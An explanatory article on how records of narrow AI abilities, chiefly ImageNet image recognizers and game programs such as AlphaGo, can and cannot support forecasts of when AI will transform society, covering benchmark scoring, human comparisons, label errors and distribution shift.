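# Using the abilities of narrow AI systems to judge how soon AI will transform society

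## What a capability baseline is and how forecasts are built on it

A capability baseline is a dated record of what AI systems can and cannot do. Forecasters start from such records when they estimate how soon AI will change society.

A short baseline for early 2016 might have three entries. First, one program could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as a person who had practised the task. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 3.57% on a standard test where a practised person had an error rate of 5.1%. Second, another program, AlphaGo, could beat a professional at the board game Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that it won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. Third, neither program could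 do the other's task.

The date on such a record matters because some results may not yet be public when it is compiled. According to a chronology from the University of Alberta, AlphaGo played Fan Hui in secret in October 2015, the paper on AlphaGo came out in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat the top player Lee Sedol by four games to one. Someone who compiled a baseline in December 2015 would have listed professional-level Go among the things AI could not do, two months after a program had done it.

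Two people can accept every entry in a baseline and still make forecasts that differ by decades, because forecasts also depend on assumptions that the baseline does not supply. Knowing what kind of systems the baseline describes and how researchers score them helps to identify those assumptions.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Both programs of 2016 were narrow systems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines narrow AI as AI specialised for one specific task or a few very similar ones. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a single trained model that people use for many tasks its developers didn't specifically build it for.

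The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurry. The interim report counts a system as general-purpose if it does a wide variety of tasks inside one domain, such as structural biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts any system built on a general-purpose model, so a chatbot model that a firm uses only to sort invoices would qualify. It also warns against confusing general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a system that could match people across most mental work. Several existing models already qualify as general-purpose AI, which is the weaker definition.

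Safety researchers now mostly study general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. In 2016, by contrast, forecasters had little evidence except from narrow systems.

Both 2016 programs used neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In an image recognizer, the colours of the pixels go in and a probability for each possible label comes out. At first the probabilities are worthless. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network does better on some numerical score, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) explains. Kaiming He and colleagues used 1.28 million labelled photographs and made up to 600,000 rounds of changes, each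 computed from 256 photographs, or up to 120 passes through the whole collection.

AlphaGo used a similar kind of network, which took in the Go board as a 19-by-19 image. The two programs therefore shared much of their design. They differed mostly in their training and in AlphaGo's use of a search procedure that looked ahead through possible moves.

Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The photograph test came from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers published labelled images for training, then released a separate set of test images without their labels. Teams submitted their programs' answers to a server, which marked them.

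The labels are withheld because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them. A capability baseline should therefore use only test results. Silver and colleagues ran into memorisation with AlphaGo when they trained a network to predict the winner of a game from a single position. They first used positions from complete human games, and the network's average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised results. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself, and the errors were 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set.

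### The other meaning of "baseline"

A human baseline, by contrast, is the measured score of particular people on a test, which researchers compare with a system's score. It depends on who takes the test. Russakovsky and colleagues took their human scores for ImageNet from two annotators. One practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images and had an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

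Later papers quoted the 5.1% figure as human performance, which is a fair shorthand for the performance of one well-practised person. But an entry in a capability baseline such as "better than people at labelling photographs" relies on a human baseline, so it is only as reliable as that comparison.

### Top-5 error and Elo ratings

The percentages above are top-5 error rates, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matches the label. ImageNet's organisers gave each photograph only one label, even if it showed several things. In their example, an image labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple. With a single guess, a program that answered "apple" would be marked wrong even though the image contains one, so the organisers allowed five. Sensible guesses still count as an error if none of them matches the label.

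For $N$ images, write $d_{ij}=0$ if guess $j$ on image $i$ matches the label and $d_{ij}=1$ if it does not. Then

$$\text{top-5 error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij}.$$

Taking the minimum means that only the best of the five guesses counts. With a thousand categories, a program that guessed at random would have a top-5 error of 99.5%. A program with a top-5 error of 3.57% fails on about 3,570 of the 100,000 test images.

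Go and chess have no answer key, so researchers measure playing strength by results against opponents. The Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for each player, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

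A win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and $E_A = 1/(1+0.1) \approx 0.91$. A should then score about 91% of the points, for example, by winning 82 games in 100 and drawing the other 18. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes, calculates 76% for a 200-point lead. Silver and colleagues give 79% for a 230-point lead, which agrees with the formula.

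The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player would change no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, and the scale can drift. In March 2024 the international chess federation, FIDE, raised the ratings of weaker players to correct years of drift. A player rated 1000 moved up to 1400 without playing any better.

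The two measures also differ in that an error rate cannot fall below zero, so a good enough program can no longer improve its score, whereas Elo ratings have no upper limit. The Buffalo notes put the best chess programs above 3600, while only 13 people have ever passed 2800.

### From a test score to a changed society

Using a narrow system's abilities to forecast when AI will transform society takes five steps, each of which can fail separately. The forecaster measures the system, compares it with people, derives a rate of progress, extrapolates from one task to general ability, and then extrapolates from general ability to the transformation of society.

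Measurement assumes that a benchmark score reflects the skill the benchmark is named for. For photographs, this assumption is less reliable than it sounds. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had people recheck the labels, and for nearly 40% of the images they chose some other label at least as often as the official one. Many images have two good answers, so this doesn't mean that 40% of the labels are wrong. But *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, are wrong, so a program that failed on those images may have given the right answer. Part of that estimate rests on a single volunteer's judgement.

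Comparing machines with people assumes that the people were suitable and the test was fair to both sides. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error rate of 6.7%, worse than the first ImageNet annotator's but much better than the second's, so the date at which machines "passed" humans depends on which annotator one picks. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first below the first annotator's 5.1%, but added that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

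Calculating a rate of progress requires at least two dated measurements on the same scale. Extrapolating it assumes that whatever drove the change between them will continue, so a forecaster has to ask what the change consisted of. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a commentary from the day before the Lee Sedol match, Miles Brundage pointed out that extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from an Elo rating of around 2200 to well over 3000. By the formula above, an 800-point lead gives an expected score of 99%. He wanted forecasters to adjust for hardware, data and team size before attributing a jump in strength to better methods.

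Forecasts that stop at this third step can be very good. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. The paper calls the quantity a forecaster extrapolates the "indicator" and the thing being forecast the "target". In the chess example, both were on the Elo scale. Most AI forecasts have had a vaguer target, such as high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers), and no metric tracks progress towards that. Forecasters then rely on judgement, usually by surveying experts, and the baseline is whatever the experts happen to have in mind.

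The fourth step assumes that skill at one task is evidence of some wider ability. This has some support, since one family of networks had worked on photographs and then on Go, and Brundage took that as evidence that the methods were fairly general. But the programs built with them were narrow, and he described the field as having "general approaches for building narrow systems", which need not bring general systems much closer. *Keep the Future Human* claims that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. If that is right, the problem is more serious, because a new success would be evidence mainly that somebody had found a usable score.

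Transformation comes last. It means a large change that AI causes in work, the economy or society, as distinct from a change in what AI can do in tests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the examples of a great rise in productivity, longer lives, and wider inequality as machines displace labour. To predict transformation from general ability, a forecaster must assume that people will use the systems widely enough to cause it, and at an acceptable cost.

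The fourth step can also be bypassed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note a suggestion that individual AI technologies, even narrow ones, could each count as a general purpose technology, which is the economists' term for something like electricity that spreads through many industries. The term doesn't refer to general-purpose AI models. If the suggestion is right, narrow systems could transform an economy without becoming general, and general ability would be the wrong thing for forecasters to wait for.

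"Near-term" also needs a definition, and ten years from the date of the baseline is a workable one. For the early 2016 baseline, that period ended in early 2026, so its near-term forecasts can be checked against what happened.

### "Already can" and "still cannot"

People argue from baselines in two directions. The first argument is that AI can already do X, so change is near. The National Science and Technology Council (2016), a White House body, made a mild version of this argument in a letter published that October. It noted that machines had surpassed humans at certain specific tasks, such as some aspects of image recognition, and reported that experts expected rapid progress in specialised AI to continue. That conclusion concerns only specialised systems and needs only the first three steps. The bolder version, that success at Go means machines will soon do most jobs, needs either all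 five steps or the alternative route through narrow technologies.

The opposite argument is that change is far off because AI still cannot do Y. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* gives two possible examples of Y, noting that no machine could listen to recordings of people for a year or two and start speaking, and that AlphaGo's software could not master chess. The argument assumes that AI will remain unable to do Y for a long time and that transformation cannot happen until it can. Winning at Go was once a popular example of Y. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, although Brundage doubted that anyone had ever polled the experts properly.

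"Cannot" is also ambiguous. The O'Reilly article says that AlphaGo's software could not master chess, but that the same general approach probably could. A limit on one trained program may not apply to the method behind it, so a forecaster who writes "cannot" in a baseline should record which of the two was tested.

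## What image recognizers could and could not do

In the 2010s, many lists of AI's abilities included the claim that machines had become better than people at recognising what is in a photograph. This claim was based on a real fall in machines' error rates and one person's score on one test.

### The ImageNet record

The ImageNet contest used 1,000 of the more than 21,000 categories in the full ImageNet collection. The 1,000 range from bagels and cash machines to about 120 breeds of dog. Teams competed for the lowest top-5 error. Russakovsky and colleagues list the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) continues the list to 2017.

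| Year | Best entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% (11.2% with extra training data) |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet was a neural network from the University of Toronto. Its closest rival in the 2012 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 26.2%, and most teams switched to AlexNet's kind of network the following year. People quote two error rates for AlexNet because its makers entered more than one version. The version with a 16.4% error rate learned only from the contest's photographs, while the one with 15.3% also learned from a larger ImageNet release from autumn 2011. The forecasting research group AI Impacts used 16.4% in *Effect of AlexNet on historic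 trends in image recognition* and 15.3% in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The 16.4% figure is better for comparisons with other years because the rules limited teams to the contest's data until 2013.

ResNet, the image recognizer in the 2016 baseline, also has two error rates. Kaiming He and colleagues report 4.49% for a single network on the 50,000 validation images, a separate set whose labels teams can see while they develop their programs. The 3.57% comes from six networks working together on the 100,000 test images. The date when machines "passed" the human error rate of 5.1% depends on whether groups of networks count. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported 4.94% in February 2015, also with six networks, but its best single network had an error rate of 5.71%. A single network beat the human figure in December, when ResNet reached 4.49%.

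In all these figures, an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses is right. With only one guess, the ResNet that had a 4.49% error rate was wrong on 19.38% of the validation images. Researchers call the share of correct first guesses top-1 accuracy, and most of the later tests use it.

The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. By then the benchmark was close to saturation, which is when the best systems score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

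### What the comparison with people can support

The annotator with the 5.1% error rate labeled about one photograph a minute, with 13 example pictures beside each category name. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that a human lead that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

A sample of 1,500 leaves a margin of error. By the usual formula, the 95% margin is

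$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times 0.949}{1500}}\approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1 percentage points, so the annotator's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. The "superhuman" 4.94% of February 2015 is well inside that range. ResNet's 3.57% is below it, so by the end of the year the machine's lead over this annotator was probably real.

The annotator and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes, and this matters more than the margin between them. Of the annotator's errors, 37% came from confusing similar kinds of animal, mostly breeds and species, and another 24% from not realising that the right category was on the list. Small or thin objects accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and photo filters for 13%, and it also had trouble with drawings, statues and plush toys. The annotator never missed an object because it was small. Most of the annotator's errors therefore came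 from not knowing the list of categories well enough, while many of GoogLeNet's came from failing to recognise things that people find obvious.

Practice also makes a large difference. AI Impacts had five people try the task without training, and they got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet beat that median in 2012. But the five were not a random sample, and they spent as long on the task as they had patience for. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* considered it infeasible to have untrained people choose among all 1,000 categories, and gave them a short list for each photograph instead.

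Later studies scored people more fairly. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a test of people on 1,000 photographs, in which five experts reviewed both their answers and those of models. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, cites a study with five participants that accepted any valid label and separated objects from living things. On objects alone, which leaves out the dog breeds, the median person was right 99% of the time and the best model 95%. Karlsson is a critic of the "superhuman" claim and gives these figures second-hand, but they fit the pattern of errors that Russakovsky and colleagues found.

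In the 2015 comparison, given five guesses, ResNet was better than one practised person at picking the label that ImageNet's organisers had attached to a photograph from the web. This was useful evidence about how machines would do at sorting such photographs into fine categories, but weak evidence about how they would handle other photographs.

### New photographs from the same source

The mildest way to test recognizers on other photographs is to use a new set collected in the same way as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected such a set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the site that supplied many of the originals, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They then ran existing recognizers on 10,000 of the new photographs.

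Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet's dropped from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%. The top-5 accuracy of the best 2018 model fell from 96% to 90%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

They split the change in error into three parts. Let $L_S$ be a model's error rate on the old test set and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new one. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the error rates it would have on unlimited supplies of photographs of the old and new kinds. Then

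$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The last bracket is chance variation from drawing the new sample, which is about one percentage point for 10,000 photographs. The bracket $L_S-L_D$ measures any overfitting to the old test that resulted from researchers tuning their programs on the same images for years. The middle bracket is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on.

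Overfitting would have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. The models kept almost the same ranking, and their new accuracy followed a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2.$$

Because the slope is greater than 1, each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. This makes distribution shift the more likely cause of the drop, and Recht and colleagues could restore the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new photographs. The programs' stable ranking contradicts Karlsson's inference from the drop that they could recognise only ImageNet's own pictures. ResNet really was better than AlexNet at recognising photographs, although its absolute score did not carry over to the new test.

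Later work found further reasons why the drop overstates how much worse the programs were at recognising things. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues report in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) that another team traced the drop to a statistical bias in how the new photographs were collected. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of it to photographs that show several things but have only one official label. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) gives two labels to 23.85% of the new photographs and more than two to another 24.03%. The drop still matters to forecasters because a careful attempt to repeat the measurement changed the score by more than ten points.

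### Unfamiliar angles and backgrounds

ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, is a much harder test. It has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object in real-life settings, with more variety in rotation, scale and contrast than ImageNet. Its makers also tried to break the usual link between an object and its background. Its licence forbids training on it. ImageNet recognizers can be scored on the 113 kinds of object that the two collections share, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that their performance was about 40–45% lower than on ImageNet.

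*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticizes Barbu and colleagues for giving recognizers whole cluttered scenes, when these programs are meant for pictures with one main object. They could have cropped each picture to the object first. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that the background causes a large part of the drop in performance, and that isolating the object, as cropping does, restores much of the lost performance.

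How much the objection matters depends on the forecast. The original drop overstates the network's weakness if someone has already located the teapot it has to identify, but a test of whether the network would work in a kitchen should include the clutter. A robot has the same difficulty. In *Are we done with object recognition?*, a 2017 study with the humanoid robot iCub, a person moved objects back and forth in front of the robot's camera. Networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs tend to show their subjects large and close, failed mostly when the object was far away.

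### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

A network's dependence on backgrounds is an example of shortcut learning. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass, a network can score well in training by detecting grass. A test set collected in the same way also shows cows on grass, so it won't expose the problem.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues examined such cases across several fields of deep learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises this line of research as showing that networks rely more on features that are easy to learn, such as background and texture, than on the features that define an object. Two kinds of experiment support this. In one, researchers erased the objects from photographs in popular collections, and networks could still predict the category from what was left. In the other, researchers added faint artificial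 patterns to the training photographs. Networks trained on these did very badly on clean test photographs, apparently because they had learned the patterns instead of the objects.

Because of shortcuts, two networks with the same test accuracy may have learned different things, and only a test that shows objects outside their usual surroundings can reveal the difference. However, a shortcut does no harm as long as conditions stay the same. A network that checks images of the same parts on the same factory belt may never receive an image on which its shortcut fails.

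Adversarial examples are a more extreme failure. They are images that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. A simplified recognizer shows how that is possible. Suppose it computes the score for a label by multiplying each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. An attacker who changes every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score, shifts the total by

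$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

ResNet took in images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of these numbers and all the weights have the same size $m$. An attacker who changes each number by $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that pushes the score the desired way, shifts it by $150{,}528\,\varepsilon m$. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\varepsilon m\approx 388\,\varepsilon m$, so the deliberate change is nearly 400 times as effective. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a program can tolerate a grainy photograph and still fail on one that looks perfect.

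Average accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't measure this weakness, which matters most where somebody has a reason to attack the system. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also found "natural" adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that fool networks. *One-Pixel Shortcut* cites them as further evidence that networks miss what makes an object what it is. These photographs prove that such failures exist, but because they were chosen for fooling networks, they can't show how often a network would fail on unselected photographs.

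### Errors in the answer key

Image recognizers were sometimes marked wrong because the labels were wrong. Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set to find out how much this had distorted the scores. They had 19 models propose labels for a trial sample, and picked six whose proposals covered nearly all the right answers. Where all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five people judged each proposed label. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, and the team discarded the 3,163 photographs that had none. Under the new labels, a program's first guess counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

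| Network | Original labels | New labels | Recht's new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.4% | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet (2015) | 78.2% | 84.8% | 67.0% |
| Noisy Student (2019) | 88.4% | 90.6% | – |

Correcting the labels does not change the progress measured in the early years. From AlexNet to ResNet, top-1 accuracy rose by 21.9 points on both the original and the new labels. From ResNet to Noisy Student, the best single network in the study, it rose by 10.1 points on the original labels but only 5.8 on the new ones, so nearly half of the later gain came from matching the original labels more closely rather than from recognizing images better.

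Beyer and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a program that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, and VGG16, a network design from 2014, matched it 60% of the time. The networks had evidently learned which label ImageNet's collection process tended to attach to such scenes. This gives them an advantage in the comparison with people, because a network learns from more than a million labelled photographs, while the human annotators had practised on a few hundred.

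The original labels scored 90.02% on the new standard, slightly below Noisy Student. Once a model outscores the original labels on that standard, further gains on the original labels are hardly evidence of better vision.

Nobody has settled how many labels are wrong, partly because "wrong" has several meanings. Russakovsky and colleagues found only about 5 bad labels among their 1,500 test photographs. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that expert reviewers checked 1,000 validation photographs whose labels an algorithm had not flagged as suspicious, and counted 160 errors. Only 32 of those photographs had a single correct label that differed from the original. Most of the others had several valid labels or none. The latest recount, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), puts incorrect labels at about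 12% of the validation set, photographs with several valid labels at 33.3%, and photographs with no object from any category at 3.8%. It adds that these errors carry over into tests derived from ImageNet, including ObjectNet and Recht's set, so evidence that image recognizers failed needs the same caution as evidence that they succeeded.

### Photographs that people need time to recognise

Most of these tests compare one kind of photograph with another without measuring how difficult either is for people. *Image recognition accuracy* (Gordon, 2024) describes how David Mayo, Jesse Cummings and colleagues at MIT measured that difficulty. They showed people photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asked them to choose the right object from 50 options. Using more than 200,000 trials, they assigned each photograph a minimum viewing time, the shortest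 exposure at which people identified it correctly.

Both collections turned out to be mostly photographs that people recognise at a glance. Larger models improved considerably on these but less on photographs that take people longer. The average score can therefore rise even when progress on hard images is slow, and forecasters who extrapolate it are mostly extrapolating progress on easy images.

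The 50-option format also makes obscure categories much less of a problem. Simon Kornblith, a researcher at Anthropic who was not involved in the study, told Gordon that people fail on the older benchmarks largely because they don't know enough dog breeds. He added that the slow photographs are generally much harder for computer vision systems, but that the best systems were only a bit worse than people. So the gap the MIT team found was already small by the end of 2023, at least for the best models.

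### Where machine vision stood in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet accuracy is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues, although the gap between machines and people that it was meant to track has closed. Specialised networks were more accurate than the practised annotator by the end of 2015 and more accurate than ImageNet's own labels by 2020.

General-purpose models that accept images now classify ImageNet images too, and ImageNet's original labels understate their ability. Using the corrected labels of Volkov and colleagues raises the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, but raises that of general-purpose models by 5–6%. This is probably because the general-purpose models had not learned ImageNet's labelling habits, so some of their correct answers were counted as wrong.

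Image recognizers have also become good enough to correct people. In an earlier study by the same group, trained annotators rechecked difficult photographs that they and OpenAI's GPT-4o had labeled differently. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and kept their original label in the rest. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models label better together than either does alone. GPT-4o was two years old by the time they published this, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

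The remaining gaps are harder to measure with a single number. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that modern models still trail human annotators at describing images in words, which takes more than naming an object. In their own relabelling, they kept running into other difficult cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror as a face. They now mark toys, reflections and objects identifiable only by reading text, so that others can score models on each separately. The photographs that need a long look may be another gap, but the MIT results are for models from 2023.

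### Two snapshots of 2015

Someone who compiled a capability baseline in December 2015 could have written either of two entries about vision, both accurate.

The first uses the headline score, top-5 error, which had fallen from 28.2% to 3.57% in five years and was now lower than a practised person's 5.1%. On this view, machines can already see as well as people, and engineers only need to adapt the technology to work that depends on sight, such as driving or reading X-rays.

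A forecast could also be based on the failures on record at the time. With one guess, the best single network was wrong on almost a fifth of the validation photographs. Even with five guesses, the program that first beat the human error rate had missed 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights. GoogLeNet, the previous year's winner, had trouble with small objects, drawings and photographs altered with filters. Nobody had tracked these weaknesses from year to year, so there was no trend to extend. A cautious forecaster would have given no date, and a pessimistic one could have predicted decades.

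Later data make it possible to put rough dates on the difference. ResNet's advertised top-1 accuracy was about 78%. By Recht's formula, a network needs about 88.7% on the old test to score that well on the new photographs:

$$\frac{78.3+20.2}{1.11}\approx 88.7.$$

Beyer and colleagues reached 89.0% in mid-2020 by combining three networks. Applying the formula to that score is an extrapolation, because the formula comes from models that scored no higher than 83%, and part of the drop it describes came from labels and collection methods. Taken at face value, though, the formula implies that machines needed another four and a half years to do as well on new photographs of the same kind as the 2015 score suggested they could. On photographs that people need time to recognise, the best systems were still slightly behind people at the end of 2023, eight years after the headline.

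## What game-playing systems could and could not do

Games avoid most of the scoring problems of image recognition because the winner is clear and there are no labels that might be wrong. A win over a champion is therefore a more reliable entry in a capability baseline than an error rate on photographs. But it shows only how well the program played one game under the conditions of one match, and those conditions were sometimes much easier for the program than the headlines suggested.

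### Eight systems and their results

The table covers the best-known game programs from 1997 to 2019. IBM built Deep Blue, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University built Pluribus, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built the other five. In self-play, a program practices against copies of itself.

| System | Built by hand | Learned, and from how much play | Best-known result |
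|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Position scoring, search, opening moves, special chips | Almost nothing | Beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| DQN (2015) | Network design and training method | Which joystick action pays off, from about 38 days of play per game | At least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Rules of Go, search, some input features | Moves and position values, from 30 million human positions and then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
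| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules of each game, search | Moves and position values, from 44 million self-play games in chess | Beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |
| MuZero (2019) | Search | The above plus its own model of each game, from about ten years of play per Atari game | Matched AlphaZero and set a new record on 57 Atari games |
| Pluribus (2019) | Simplified version of poker, search | A betting strategy, from eight days of self-play on one server | Beat professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands |
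| OpenAI Five (2019) | Item purchases, rewards for intermediate goals | Play in real time, from about 45,000 years of self-play | Beat Dota 2 world champions OG 2–0 with 17 of 117 characters |
| AlphaStar (2019) | Structure of the practice league, cap on action speed | Play in real time, from 971,000 human games and then 44 days of self-play | Ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players |

Deep Blue was almost entirely hand-built. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe it as a complex handcrafted evaluation function combined with alpha-beta search. An evaluation function turns a position into a number. Engineers choose features $\phi_i$ of the position, such as the pieces left or the safety of the king, give each a weight $w_i$, and add them up:

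$$v=\sum_i w_i\phi_i.$$

Alpha-beta search looks ahead through moves and replies, and abandons a line once it is provably no better than one already found. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second this way. An earlier version lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, according to El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026).

DQN used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that bring a reward. Its input was the last few frames of the screen, and its reward came from the game's score. For each joystick action $a$ on a screen $s$, a network estimated the points still to come, $Q(s,a)$. Training pushed the estimates towards

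$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate gain, $s'$ the next screen, and $\gamma$ a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. The estimate for one screen thus borrows from the estimate for the next, and knowledge of a reward spreads backwards to the actions that led to it. DeepMind called the result "human-level", which meant three-quarters of the score of one tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

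Poker adds hidden cards, so a good player has to be unpredictable. Pluribus learned by counterfactual regret minimisation. After each practice hand, it calculated how much more each alternative action would have won, and added that to a running total called the regret. It then chose actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If raising had a regret of 3, calling 1 and folding less than zero, it would raise 75% of the time and call 25%. Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands against five professionals at a time. The standard error was 2.5, so the evidence that it was better than the professionals was good but not overwhelming, even after 10,000 hands. Every player started each hand with the same number of chips, which doesn't happen in an ordinary game.

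### How AlphaGo worked

The AlphaGo paper by Silver and colleagues uses estimates of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly $35^{80}\approx 10^{123}$ possible sequences of moves in chess and $250^{150}\approx 10^{360}$ in Go. No program can search all of them in either game, but chess programs could stop after some moves and score the resulting position with a handcrafted evaluation function. Nobody had found a good enough evaluation function for Go. AlphaGo learned one from data, along with which moves were worth searching.

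AlphaGo's training began with supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. The examples were 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, each paired with the move the human player chose. A 13-layer policy network learned to assign a probability to every legal move. On positions it had not seen in training, its first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. DeepMind also trained a much simpler policy that matched only 24.2% of the moves but chose each move in 2 microseconds, while the network took 3 milliseconds.

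The policy network had learned to imitate people, which is a different goal from winning, so in the next stage a copy of it played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made each move in a won game slightly more likely and each move in a lost game slightly less likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

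The third stage used self-play games to train the value network, which predicts the winner and had at first memorised the results of human games. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out many times with the stronger policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search runs many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it picks the move $a$ with the largest value of

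$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, $P$ is the probability from the policy network, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move. Suppose two moves have the same $Q$, the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and the constant of proportionality is 1. The search starts with the first move. After six visits, that move's bonus has shrunk to $0.6/7\approx 0.086$, below the other's 0.1, so the next simulation tries the second move. The policy network therefore guides the search but cannot permanently rule out a move.

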